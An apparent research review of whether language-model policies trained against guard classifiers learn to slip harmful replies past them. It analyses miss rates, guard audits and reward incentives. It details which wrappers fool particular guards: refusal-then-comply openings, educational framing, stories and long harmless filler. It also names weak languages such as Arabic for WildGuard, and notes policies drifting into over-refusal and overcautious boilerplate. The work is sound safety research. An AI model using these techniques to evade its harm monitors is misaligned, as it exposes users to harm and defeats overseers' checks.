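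A smaller share would not help, because the miss has the highest score of the eight and would be the last reply counted. The objective needs a different score. If people rated the replies and gave the miss −10 as well, the two lowest scores would both be −10. Replacing the miss with a safe answer would then raise the objective from −10 to −7.5, and turning the caught answer into a second miss would not raise it.

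## Undetected harm in policies trained against a classifier

In the main Llama run of Lee and colleagues, the miss rate (the share of harmful replies that the classifier missed) rose even as missed replies became rarer overall. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern more clearly, because people labelled the replies. Wen, Ke and colleagues looked for failures in toxicity classifiers, which label text as toxic or non-toxic and were the forerunners of guard models. Their models and classifiers are now old, but the experiment separates effects that later studies mostly don't.

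The policy was LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had already tuned towards implied toxicity, meaning insulting or prejudiced content without openly abusive words. The prompts came from BAD, a dataset of nearly 6,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies. The full reward combined a penalty proportional to the probability of toxicity, as estimated by a small classifier trained on BAD, with a bonus for implied toxicity. The researchers also ran ablations, training versions with one term removed to see what each contributed. Three annotators labelled each test reply, and the researchers counted how many of the toxic replies five classifiers missed.

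The version with only the classifier penalty is closest to ordinary training on a harm reward. The first two columns of figures in the table come from Wen and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication and subtraction.

| Reward | Toxic replies | Average miss rate | Undetected toxic replies, share of all replies | Detected toxic replies, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
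| None (starting model) | 54.02% | 76.67% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| Classifier penalty only | 20.90% | 86.34% | 18.0% | 2.9% |
| Implied-toxicity reward only | 54.61% | 81.75% | 44.6% | 10.0% |
| Both terms | 58.84% | 86.58% | 50.9% | 7.9% |

With the penalty alone, the average miss rate rose by almost ten percentage points, yet undetected toxicity fell from 41% of all replies to 18%. If U is the undetected share and D the detected share, then

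miss rate = U / (U + D)

This fraction rises whenever D falls by a larger proportion than U, even if both fall. Here D fell by 77% and U by 56%. A rising miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned an exploit.

The average covers five classifiers, and the paper does not give their separate miss rates for the penalty-only version. Undetected toxicity must still have fallen for each of them. Before training, the classifier with the lowest miss rate missed 58.34% of toxic replies, or 31.5% of all replies. After training, only 20.90% of all replies were toxic, including those the classifiers caught.

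The fall is also larger than simple filtering would produce. The BAD classifier missed 64.29% of the starting model's toxic replies. Those it missed made up 34.7% of all replies, and those it caught made up 19.3%. If training had only removed the caught replies and kept the rest in proportion, undetected toxicity would have risen to 43% (34.7/80.7). Instead, all toxic replies, caught and missed, made up less than half that share. A likely reason is that the penalty used the classifier's probability instead of its label. A toxic reply with a score of 0.3 passes as non-toxic but still gets a lower reward than a harmless reply with a score of 0.05. This fits the contrast that Lee and colleagues later found between probability and yes-or-no rewards.

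The penalty-only policy meets the first two conditions for a discovered exploit, because classifiers passed many replies that people judged toxic, but it fails the third. One kind of toxic reply could still have become more common even though the total fell. The published figures can't rule this out because they don't break down this policy's replies by kind.

### A reward that asked for implied toxicity

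When Wen and colleagues trained with both terms, the share of replies that people judged toxic but the classifiers passed rose to about 51%. The second term deliberately rewarded implied toxicity. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade classifiers when the reward favors harm, but not that a reward meant to reduce harm would have the same effect.

The classifier penalty and the implied-toxicity reward also interacted. The penalty alone cut undetected toxicity from 41% to 18%, but when it was combined with the reward, undetected toxicity rose from 45% to 51%. The policy could avoid the penalty by becoming either harmless or harder to detect, and the implied-toxicity reward discouraged it from becoming harmless. When the researchers weighted the penalty too heavily, toxicity itself dropped substantially, much as it did with the penalty alone.

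The percentages for the fully trained policy correspond closely to whole numbers out of 311 replies, of which 183 were toxic. If the samples for the other versions were similarly small, chance could explain the difference between 45% and 51%, but is unlikely to explain the fall from 41% to 18%.

The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also gives a lower score to refusal, one of the harmless options. But its helpfulness term doesn't require harmful responses, so Wen and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this reward makes a policy more likely to produce them in forms the classifier misses.

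BAD was the only one of the five classifiers used in the reward, but the other four also missed a larger share of toxic replies after training with both terms. The BAD classifier's miss rate rose from 64.29% to 90.16%. The rate rose from 69.05% to 82.51% for a classifier trained on another dataset, ToxiGen, and from 58.34% to 62.85% for a prompted OpenAI language model. Two commercial services, Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation, already missed more than 94% of the starting model's toxic replies, and their miss rates rose to 99.55% and 97.81%.

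Such transfer makes outside judges less reliable, because a policy that learns to evade one classifier may evade others that never influenced its reward. However, part of the transfer came from a general move towards subtler text, which every classifier missed more often, rather than from the BAD classifier. The implied-toxicity reward alone raised the average miss rate from 76.67% to 81.75%, about half of the total increase. In the same experiments, miss rates also increased with the size of the policy, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

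Wen and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the BAD dataset plus 4,000 labelled toxic replies, half from the trained policy and half from GPT-3.5-turbo. The original BAD classifier caught 18 of the trained policy's 183 toxic replies (a recall of 9.84%), and the new one caught 144 (78.69%). Most of the improvement didn't require examples from the trained policy, since a version of the new classifier trained without them reached 71.58%. Recall doesn't measure how often a classifier flags harmless replies. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the new classifier, so the 78.69% applies only to a fixed set of replies.

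### Two outside judges in the Qwen3Guard experiment

A similar rise in the miss rate appears in the Qwen Team's experiment, though without human labels. Before training, the larger of the two outside judges, Qwen3-235B, called 52.5% of the replies unsafe, and WildGuard called 35.3% unsafe. Even if Qwen3-235B also flagged every reply that WildGuard flagged, WildGuard missed at least 33% of the replies that Qwen3-235B called unsafe. After training without reasoning under the hybrid reward, the two judges called 13.5% and 1.9% of the replies unsafe, which raises that minimum to 86%.

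The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't give the overlap between the two judges' flags, but the totals can be used to calculate a range for how many replies only the larger judge flagged. That number is lowest if the flags overlap as much as possible and highest if they don't overlap at all.

| Policy | Unsafe, larger judge | Unsafe, WildGuard | Minimum miss rate of WildGuard | Flagged by the larger judge only, share of all replies |
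|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 52.5% | 35.3% | 33% | 17.2% to 52.5% |
| Without reasoning, hybrid reward | 13.5% | 1.9% | 86% | 11.6% to 13.5% |
| With reasoning, before training | 56.2% | 41.0% | 27% | 15.2% to 56.2% |
| With reasoning, hybrid reward | 16.6% | 2.6% | 84% | 14.0% to 16.6% |

Without reasoning, the share of replies that only the larger judge flagged must have fallen, because its highest possible value after training is below its lowest possible value before. With reasoning, the ranges overlap slightly, so the share could have risen, but only if the larger judge also flagged nearly all the replies that WildGuard flagged before training and few of those that WildGuard flagged afterwards. Undetected harm almost certainly fell while the miss rate rose sharply, as in the penalty-only version of the 2023 experiment.

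The remaining replies could still include exploits that grew from a small base, but a simpler explanation is that the two judges may use different thresholds for harm. The larger judge was already stricter before training. If both judges rank replies by severity and WildGuard flags only the more severe ones, the figures would mean that severe replies fell from 35.3% to 1.9% and moderately harmful ones from 17.2% to 11.6%. Training that makes replies less severe would produce this pattern without any exploit, because some severe replies would become moderate while some moderate ones became safe.

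Other safety training has produced such a shift. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to give the most useful answer that is still safe, rather than only choosing whether to comply or refuse. The training moved replies from more severe to less severe categories of harm, both among unsafe replies alone and as a share of all replies.

The Qwen Team also documents differences in standards between guards. WildGuard agreed well with the labels in one public benchmark, Aegis, but was too restrictive for another, OpenAI's moderation set. That comparison used prompts, and the team found the inconsistency less pronounced for replies. Different standards could plausibly explain the gap, but the report does not test this directly.

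A third possible explanation is the reward formula itself. Read literally, the hybrid formula differs from the guard-only reward in giving a reply labelled "controversial" its full helpfulness score. Qwen3Guard may therefore have given that label to some of the replies that the larger judge flagged. In those cases the guard would have made no error, and the policy would have learned to write replies that the formula rewarded.

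The larger judge isn't wholly independent of the reward either. It was a version of Qwen3-235B, whose votes helped label part of Qwen3Guard's training data. If the guard learned to miss some of the harm that Qwen3-235B misses, the judge would miss it too, and the 13.5% would be too low.

None of the three conditions is established for this policy. The reward used Qwen3Guard's verdict, and there is no published count of the flagged replies that Qwen3Guard passed. People didn't label the replies, and undetected harm went down, as far as two judges can show. If the percentages cover either the 2,000 harmful prompts or all 2,210, the run without reasoning has between 232 and 298 disputed replies, which is few enough to read.

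### Human ratings of detoxified models

Researchers compared classifier scores with human ratings before reinforcement learning on guard verdicts became common. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in three ways: removing documents with high toxicity scores from its training data, filtering its outputs with a classifier, and using another classifier to steer its internal state as it generated text. For each version, at least three annotators rated each of 300 prompt continuations. Average human toxicity ratings fell largely in step with Perspective API scores.

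Perspective API and human raters disagreed mainly over harmless text that the classifier rated as toxic, whereas an exploit would produce harmful text that it rated as safe. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective API still rated as likely toxic were false alarms, and the share of false alarms grew with the strength of the intervention. Mentions of identity groups were a common cause. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues thought it unclear whether lowering already very low automatic scores would further reduce toxicity as people judge it.

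These false alarms and the rising miss rates both occur because optimising against a classifier mostly removes the harmful text that the classifier recognises. False alarms then make up a larger share of the text it still flags, and it misses a larger share of the harmful text that remains. Both error rates can therefore rise while the model improves.

The study was not well suited to finding misses. The researchers oversampled continuations with high toxicity scores, because random sampling would have produced very few, and weighted the ratings to correct for this. Misses have low scores, so the sample contained fewer of them than a random sample would have. A large hidden increase in toxicity would probably have shown up in the weighted averages, but a small one might not have. The methods also gave the model less opportunity to find an exploit than reinforcement learning does, since none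 of them repeatedly rewarded the model for its own successful outputs.

*DExperts* (2021) reports a human evaluation of another method that steers a model as it writes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 960 pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and chose the less toxic one in each pair. They chose DExperts' output more often than the output of any of the four alternatives, which included unmodified GPT-2. The prompts were all non-toxic, and choices between two texts don't show how many harmful texts a classifier passed.

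The human ratings in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* have a similar limit. Reviewers saw anonymised replies side by side in random order and rated the safety of each from 0 to 3. Average ratings can show whether one model is safer than another, but to count the harmful replies that a guard missed, researchers would also need the guard's verdict on each reply.

### Guard-trained policies with rising misses

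The strongest candidates for discovered exploits are the two Llama runs in which Lee and colleagues used Jev's yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Misses rose in both runs when measured with Qwen3Guard, the main outside judge. The rise was smaller when measured with the second outside judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, going from 1.42% to 1.98% of replies to harmful prompts in one run and from 1.49% to 2.16% in the other.

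The form of the reward is a plausible cause, because the runs with the probability reward used the same judge. A test with another judge gave weaker support. When GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts provided the harm reward, Qwen3Guard found more misses in both Llama runs, but neither increase was statistically significant. On the second policy, Qwen2.5-7B, misses fell in both runs, but again not significantly. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's yes-or-no reward on that policy, so the effect may depend on the model.

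They also divided the prompts by subject. Under the yes-or-no reward, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard counted as misses rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs on medical and mental-health prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the other harmful prompts. Only the increases on health prompts were significant, but health prompts made up just a tenth of the harmful prompts. In the first run, they contributed about 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.5 points to the overall increase, while the other prompts contributed about 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.0 points, or two-thirds of the total. The larger increases on health prompts therefore do not show that the policy had found an exploit specific to health.

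The health result has other weaknesses. The researchers chose this division after seeing the data, the first 50 steps of each run contained fewer than 60 harmful health prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on those prompts. A new run on health prompts alone would be a better test.

When the reward was WildGuard's probability, the two outside judges gave different results on whether undetected harm increased. In one run, the share of replies to harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b flagged fell from about 9.8% in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in the second half. Over the same period, the share it flagged but WildGuard confidently passed rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%. In the second run, that share rose from 1.18% to 1.54%, which was not significant. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the share of misses barely changed in either run, staying between 0.16% and 0.27%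 of replies.

Most of the replies behind the significant increase begin with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Of the 310 late replies that gpt-oss-120b counted as misses, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that inserting refusal wording into a harmful reply could change the verdicts of Qwen3Guard and of guards trained on WildGuard's dataset, which may explain the difference. If that happened here, the guard in the reward and the main outside judge had the same weakness, and only the second judge could detect the change.

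The benchmark evidence is mixed. On HarmBench, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two WildGuard runs. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts with its own automatic grader, the average score (higher means more harmful) rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. Both scores are low, but the increase is consistent with the second judge's finding.

The WildGuard case meets the first condition and, according to one judge in one run, the third. It is unclear whether it meets the second, because no person labeled these replies and the two models that judged them gave conflicting verdicts. The verdicts of both outside judges support the yes-or-no runs, but those runs also lack human labels.

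More capable judges may also miss this harm. In the human audit of two runs with Jev's probability as the reward, the final label was harmful for 10 replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one of them, the same one. The two human annotators did not agree that any of the 10 replies was harmful, so the nine that both models missed may be hard cases for people too.

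To confirm an increase, people would have to label replies from both the beginning and the end of a run, because the outside judge's accuracy can change as the replies change. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a policy trained against a guard. In the audited runs, people checked a small sample of 18 late misses identified by Qwen3Guard and confirmed 2 (11%). If the same share applied throughout the first yes-or-no run, confirmed misses would have risen from about 0.27% to 0.43% of replies to harmful prompts. If people would have confirmed 20% of the early misses and still 11% of the late ones, the rate would have fallen from about 0.48% to 0.43%.

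## Reassuring text around harmful content

In a WildGuard run by Lee and colleagues, undetected harm rose mostly because of replies that open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. This is one form of a wider pattern, in which a reply gives harmful content in full and in plain words but surrounds it with text that suggests caution or a good purpose. That text may be a disclaimer, ethical commentary, a refusal that the rest of the reply ignores, a claim that the material is for a course, or a story in which the content appears. The pattern differs from implied toxicity, where the harmful meaning is hard to see, and from partial compliance, where the reply withholds part of the content.

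Audits of guard models show that reassuring text around harmful content changes some guards' verdicts. There is much less evidence that policies learn to write such text during training.

### Why an apology can look like safety

A guard model learns from labelled examples, in which safe replies to harmful requests are often refusals. Refusals often begin with an apology, so an apology helps to predict the label "safe". *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) describes a hypothetical dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that agrees with the human labels on such data may have learned to recognise harm or only apologies.

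For illustration, suppose that an apology opens 80% of the safe replies in a guard's training data and 5% of the unsafe ones. An apology then makes "safe" 16 times more likely relative to "unsafe" (0.80/0.05). This is sound reasoning for someone who has seen only the apology. Once the rest of the reply is known, the apology says nothing more about harm, but a guard that still counts it as a separate clue computes

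odds of "unsafe" with the apology = odds of "unsafe" from the rest of the reply / 16

If the rest of the reply would give a 90% probability of "unsafe", an added apology lowers the odds from 9 to 0.56 and the probability to 36%, so the guard passes the reply. If the rest would give 99%, the probability falls only to 86%, and the guard still flags the reply. An apology therefore changes the verdict mainly on replies the guard was less sure about. Offline tests by Lee and colleagues fit this account. When they appended an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to harmful replies, at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts changed, and none of its confident ones did.

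Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured the effect of apologies on 11 language models that acted as judges. These were general-purpose models, not dedicated guard models, and they compared two replies instead of labelling one. In one test, each judge saw a reply and a copy of it with an apology in front, and had to say which was safer or declare a tie, which was the right answer. Nine of the judges preferred the copy with the apology, by margins of 39 to about 98 percentage points. One judge almost always declared a tie, and one preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

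The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points, apparently because differences in content outweighed the apology in many pairs. Judges that agreed more with human annotators weren't reliably less affected by apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases opposed each other, was more robust than most single judges but still favoured apologies.

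Correlations in training data don't explain all of the results. Safe replies to requests for misinformation often cite sources, so an invented source should also have made a reply look safer. Instead, about half of the judges rated such replies as less safe, and the other judges' ratings hardly changed. Neither Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant nor the guard audits described below traced an error to particular training examples, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

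### Fixed sentences around unchanged replies

In their audit of September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested dedicated guards as well as general-purpose judges. The 600 replies came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attempts. Of the nine fixed passages that the researchers added, which they call wrappers, six were meant to make harmful replies look safe and three to make refusals look dangerous. Since the replies themselves did not change, a correct verdict on the original should also have been correct on the wrapped version. For harmful replies, the flip rate is

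flip rate = replies flagged without the wrapper but passed with it / replies flagged without the wrapper

The table gives flip rates in per cent for three of the eight judges, one of them under two different prompts. Zhou and colleagues count each of those prompts as a separate judge.

| Text added to a harmful reply | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt |
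|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before it | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Ethical commentary before it | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Imitation reasoning before it | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Moral warning after it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Educational framing before it | 12.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal before it | 8.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 1.7 |

The judges had different weaknesses. Educational framing had the largest effect on Llama Guard 4 but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, which was most sensitive to an opening refusal. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard that reasons before it answers, no wrapper had a flip rate above 1.2%, which is below its noise floor of 1.5%. Guards can therefore be robust to this kind of text.

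Llama Guard 4 missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies when they had no reassuring text around them. With educational framing, it missed 56, or 19%, because it passed 34 replies that it had flagged before and flagged one that it had passed. With an opening refusal instead, it missed 46.

A moral warning at the end had the opposite effect. With it, Llama Guard 4 missed 7 replies instead of 23 and still flagged every reply it had flagged without the warning. One possible reason is that the warning calls the preceding content dangerous, which a guard may treat as evidence of harm. A harm reward from this guard would favour caution before harmful content and discourage a warning after it.

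Zhou and colleagues distinguish wrappers that only change the tone, such as a disclaimer, from wrappers that add a claim, such as the statement that a course needs the material. For Llama Guard 4, the average flip rate was 1.7% for tone-only wrappers and 5.3% for wrappers that add a claim. An added claim changes what the message asserts, so it's debatable whether the change is only one of style. However, a false claim about purpose doesn't remove the harmful content that the guard was supposed to detect. The evidence for plain disclaimers is weaker, because a flip rate of 2.2% corresponds to only six replies, and Zhou and colleagues treat the effects of individual tone-only wrappers as suggestive.

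Human annotators also checked a sample of 100 flips. In 44 of these, a wrapper had made a harmful reply look safe, and the annotators confirmed that the judge was wrong in all 44. One of the two annotators was an author of the paper, and the independent annotator saw only part of the sample. The replies came from four older models, and about 60% of them broke off mid-sentence at a length limit. The two most effective wrappers combined several elements, so the audit can't show which words caused the flips.

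### Why repeatable errors matter in training

A guard that misses 12% of harmful answers may give every harmful answer a 12% chance of passing each time, or it may always pass the same 12% and always catch the others. These two kinds of guard affect training very differently.

The Qwen Team's hybrid reward gives a flagged answer −10, a refusal −5 and any other answer its helpfulness score. If the guard passes any given harmful answer 12% of the time, a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 2 receives 0.12 × 2 − 0.88 × 10 = −8.56 on average. That is worse than a refusal, so training discourages harmful answers on every prompt. If the guard always passes the harmful answer to a particular prompt, that answer receives 2, which is 7 points more than a refusal. Training can then reinforce the answer on that prompt and similar ones, even though harmful answers to other prompts still lose reward.

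Llama Guard 4's errors were almost entirely repeatable. Zhou and colleagues scored each reply with educational framing three times, and 11.9% of the replies that the guard had originally flagged passed all three times. If each verdict had been independent, with a 12.3% chance of passing, only about 0.2% would have passed all three times. With an opening refusal instead of educational framing, 7.9% passed all three times.

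GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were less consistent. They varied between attempts for 10% of the replies with an opening refusal, compared with 0.5% of the originals. But 14.4% of the replies it had correctly flagged passed on all three attempts once the refusal was added, and a majority vote reduced the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Scoring each reply several times therefore removes little of the undeserved reward.

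The errors also depended on the subject. Educational framing flipped 35% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on privacy and 33% on disinformation, but none on malware and hacking. The categories are small, so these figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, a policy could gain reward by adding the framing to harmful prose on some subjects. The average flip rate of 12.3% would understate the incentive on those subjects.

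The KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose the starting model opens one reply in 1,000 with a certain reassuring sentence and the trained policy opens every reply with it. The penalty before weighting is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. With the weight of 0.001 that Lee and colleagues mostly used, it falls to about 0.007, while a reply that passes can earn a reward of 1.

Refusals and disclaimers are common in the output of safety-trained models, so a policy is more likely to try them during training than a claim about an accredited course. The reward formula also matters, because under the hybrid reward an opening refusal can lose the helpfulness score, while a disclaimer or educational framing need not. The harm reward of Lee and colleagues had no penalty for refusing a harmful request, so a policy could open with a refusal without losing reward.

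### A prompt that asks only about content

The table's two GPT-4o-mini columns differ only in the prompt. The general prompt already included instructions to judge the content rather than the tone, and to treat a reply as unsafe if it refuses and then gives operational detail. An opening refusal still flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under that prompt.

The shorter prompt follows the style of the StrongREJECT benchmark. It instructs the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to decide only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content is present. The flip rate fell to 1.7% with this prompt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the judge, since the replies and the underlying model were the same. However, the prompt's wording can't be the full explanation, because gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used the general prompt and was hardly affected by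 any wrapper.

The content-only prompt, which is shorter, may have raised the number of false alarms. Adding a lecture about danger after a refusal flipped 2.3% of the correct verdicts under this prompt and 0.4% under the general one. In training, such errors would take reward away from harmless refusals.

Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 only in its standard format, so they did not test whether a similar instruction would help it. They also did not train a policy against either prompt. Wang offers indirect evidence from mathematics, where policies exploited judges less deeply when the judges were better at separating right from wrong answers before training. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. With so few combinations, Wang could not separate the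 effects of the judge's accuracy and its lead over the policy.

In their question, Lee and colleagues also told Jev to judge a reply's content and ignore any claim the reply makes about its own safety. This may have helped Jev resist appended sentences, but the misses that outside judges found still increased with the yes-or-no reward. Such an instruction can address one weakness and leave others that the policy can exploit.

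### Stories and harmless filler

A policy can also change the style of the whole reply instead of adding a fixed wrapper around it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested style changes on 100 replies from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each reply as a list, as formal news or as a story. Human labellers then judged the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and their label for every story matched the original.

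| Judge | Miss rate, original replies | Miss rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The miss rate rose by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier and by 0.20 for ShieldGemma, a guard based on Google's Gemma model. For WildGuard, the paper's results table shows a rise from 0.02 to 0.12, or from one miss to six among 50 harmful replies, although the paper's text gives the increase as 0.12. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. It missed two harmful originals but only one harmful story, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18.

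Fiction misled only some of the guards. The formal news style doubled the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier to 0.24 but did not change the miss rates of WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. Lists made little difference to any of the four guards.

The test is less controlled than one with fixed wrappers, because a rewrite can drop or blur details. Matching labels make a large change in harm unlikely, but a story can get the same label as the original and still be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

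In a training study, Lee and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to measure how often harmful requests succeeded on that benchmark. If a policy moved towards narrative replies during training, part of any drop in the success rate could come from harmful replies that the classifier missed. Nothing in their published results suggests that this happened.

Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, in which they added long harmless answers to the replies. When harmless text followed the original reply, WildGuard labelled all 100 replies safe, including the 50 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 was more robust, but its miss rate rose from 0.04 to 0.28 when harmless text came both before and after the reply. With enough added text, the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier reached 0.94.

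Lee and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens during training, which leaves limited space for both a complete harmful answer and long harmless filler. A longer cap would make this exploit more practical.

### Harmless boilerplate in trained policies

Reinforcement learning has repeatedly taught models to add reassuring stock phrases, though in the best-known cases the rest of the reply was harmless. A simple test for an exploit is to remove the phrases and judge the remaining text. If that text is harmful, the reply may be an exploit. Otherwise, the phrases are boilerplate, which can make replies worse but doesn't conceal harmful content.

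In an early example from Anthropic, *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose the more harmless of two replies according to written principles. They trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for harmlessness. Policies trained for too long reacted too harshly to harmful prompts or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to such prompts. In one published example, the model firmly rejects a racist claim and then assures the user of their worth, although the reply would be harmless without that assurance.

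Human comparisons support this reading. Crowdworkers rated the models trained with AI feedback as significantly more harmless than models trained on human preferences. A separate model's harmfulness scores for replies to 64 test prompts also fell steadily during training.

The phrases may have accumulated because of the type of reward. A preference model can keep giving higher scores as replies sound more caring. With a guard's yes-or-no verdict, the reward stops rising once a reply passes, and if the guard's probability is the reward, it can rise only slightly as it nears its limit. Such boilerplate may therefore be more typical of training with preference models than with guards.

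Bai and colleagues reported several changes that seemed to improve the replies. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles to generate the labels. For models that did not reason before choosing, using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than using 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues later found that probabilities had a similar advantage when the reward came from a guard, though they measured undetected harm, not stock phrases.

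*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) shows a related drift on a harmless question, whether the model would choose immortality or limitless power. At the start of the run the model gave a reasoned preference, and after 100 steps it still chose immortality. After 250 steps it declined to answer and suggested doctors, lawyers, counsellors and mental health resources. This advice was irrelevant, but it did not accompany harmful content.

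Later work describes similar behavior. Miao and colleagues' examples of reward hacking include a refusal about self-harm followed by general health advice, which they classify as overcautious. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists over-refusal, invented evidence and collapse into a template as the main forms of reward hacking in models that answer safety questions about images. Neither source describes reassurance that hides a harmful answer.

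### Harmful content after a refusal

Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs are the closest known case of a policy learning to surround harmful content with reassuring text. When gpt-oss-120b classified a reply to a harmful prompt as harmful, WildGuard confidently passed it 9.7% of the time in the first 50 steps of one run and 66.0% of the time in the second half. In the other run, the share rose from 8.7% to 58.5%. Most of the increase occurred because training removed harm that WildGuard could detect.

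Filtering alone does not explain the rise in these misses as a share of all replies. In the first run, filtering would have raised that share from 0.95% to only about 1.04%, but it actually rose to 2.01%. In the second run, filtering would have raised it from 1.18% to about 1.35%, and it actually rose to 1.54%, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

Replies that open with a refusal and then comply could have become more common even if the policy gained nothing from the harmful part. GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a reply the same advantage. When a plain refusal scores higher than an openly harmful answer, the update makes the refusal's opening words more likely. Replies that go on to comply can start with the same words. Suppose that before training, half of all replies open with a refusal and 2% of those continue with harmful content, which is 1% of all replies.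 If training raises the share of opening refusals to 95% and the 2% stays the same, these harmful replies rise to 1.9% of the total. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In their audit, Eiras and colleagues found that WildGuard was highly sensitive to harmless text around a reply, which makes such an effect more plausible. But they used long harmless answers, not refusals, and Zhou and colleagues did not test WildGuard. The lack of human labels for these replies is a larger gap in the evidence.

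No published study appears to show a policy learning to place disclaimers, ethical commentary, educational framing or fiction around harmful content because a guard's verdict rewarded it. The evidence that such text could earn this reward comes entirely from guard audits.

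## Other languages, encodings and unreadable text

Guard models are trained mostly on readable text in a few languages. A policy could move away from such text by replying in a language the guard handles poorly, encoding its reply, or writing unreadable text. Some guards are much less accurate outside English. But the policies known to have drifted into mixed languages or empty phrases were rewarded for correct answers, with no guard checking for harm.

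### Guard accuracy by language

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on PolyGuard-Response, a test set of replies in 17 languages. The table gives F1 scores for four of these languages.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
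| PolyGuard | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict mode | 79.3 | 79.0 | 76.1 | 78.6 |

WildGuard scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, but less than 4 points lower in Spanish and Chinese. Qwen3Guard-4B scores less than a point lower in Arabic than in English, although Arabic made up only 4.7% of its training data and English made up 21.9%. The Qwen Team both built this guard and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. PolyGuard, from another group, also does well in Arabic, which suggests that the weakness comes from particular guards rather than the language.

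An F1 score does not reveal the miss rate. It combines precision P, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful replies that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The miss rate is 1 − recall. WildGuard's Arabic score of 44.4 could come from 90% precision and 29.5% recall, a miss rate of 70.5%, or from 30% precision and 85.4% recall, a miss rate of 14.6%. In the first case, a policy could gain reward by giving harmful answers in Arabic. In the second, replying in Arabic would often reduce its reward, because the guard would flag many harmless replies.

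Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall must be at least F1/(2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction. WildGuard's miss rate on this test set is therefore at most 40.6% in English and 71.5% in Arabic. Under the Qwen Team's hybrid reward, a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 2 earns the same reward on average as a refusal when the guard model's miss rate is about 42%. If WildGuard supplied the verdicts, its average miss rate could exceed that level in Arabic but not in English.

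The prompt's language also affects the reward, because an Arabic answer to an English question would probably get a low helpfulness score. At a score of −4, the break-even miss rate rises to 83%, above the highest possible average miss rate for WildGuard in Arabic. An Arabic answer to an Arabic question doesn't incur this penalty. The policy is therefore less likely to switch languages to evade the guard than to keep giving harmful replies to prompts in languages the guard classifies poorly.

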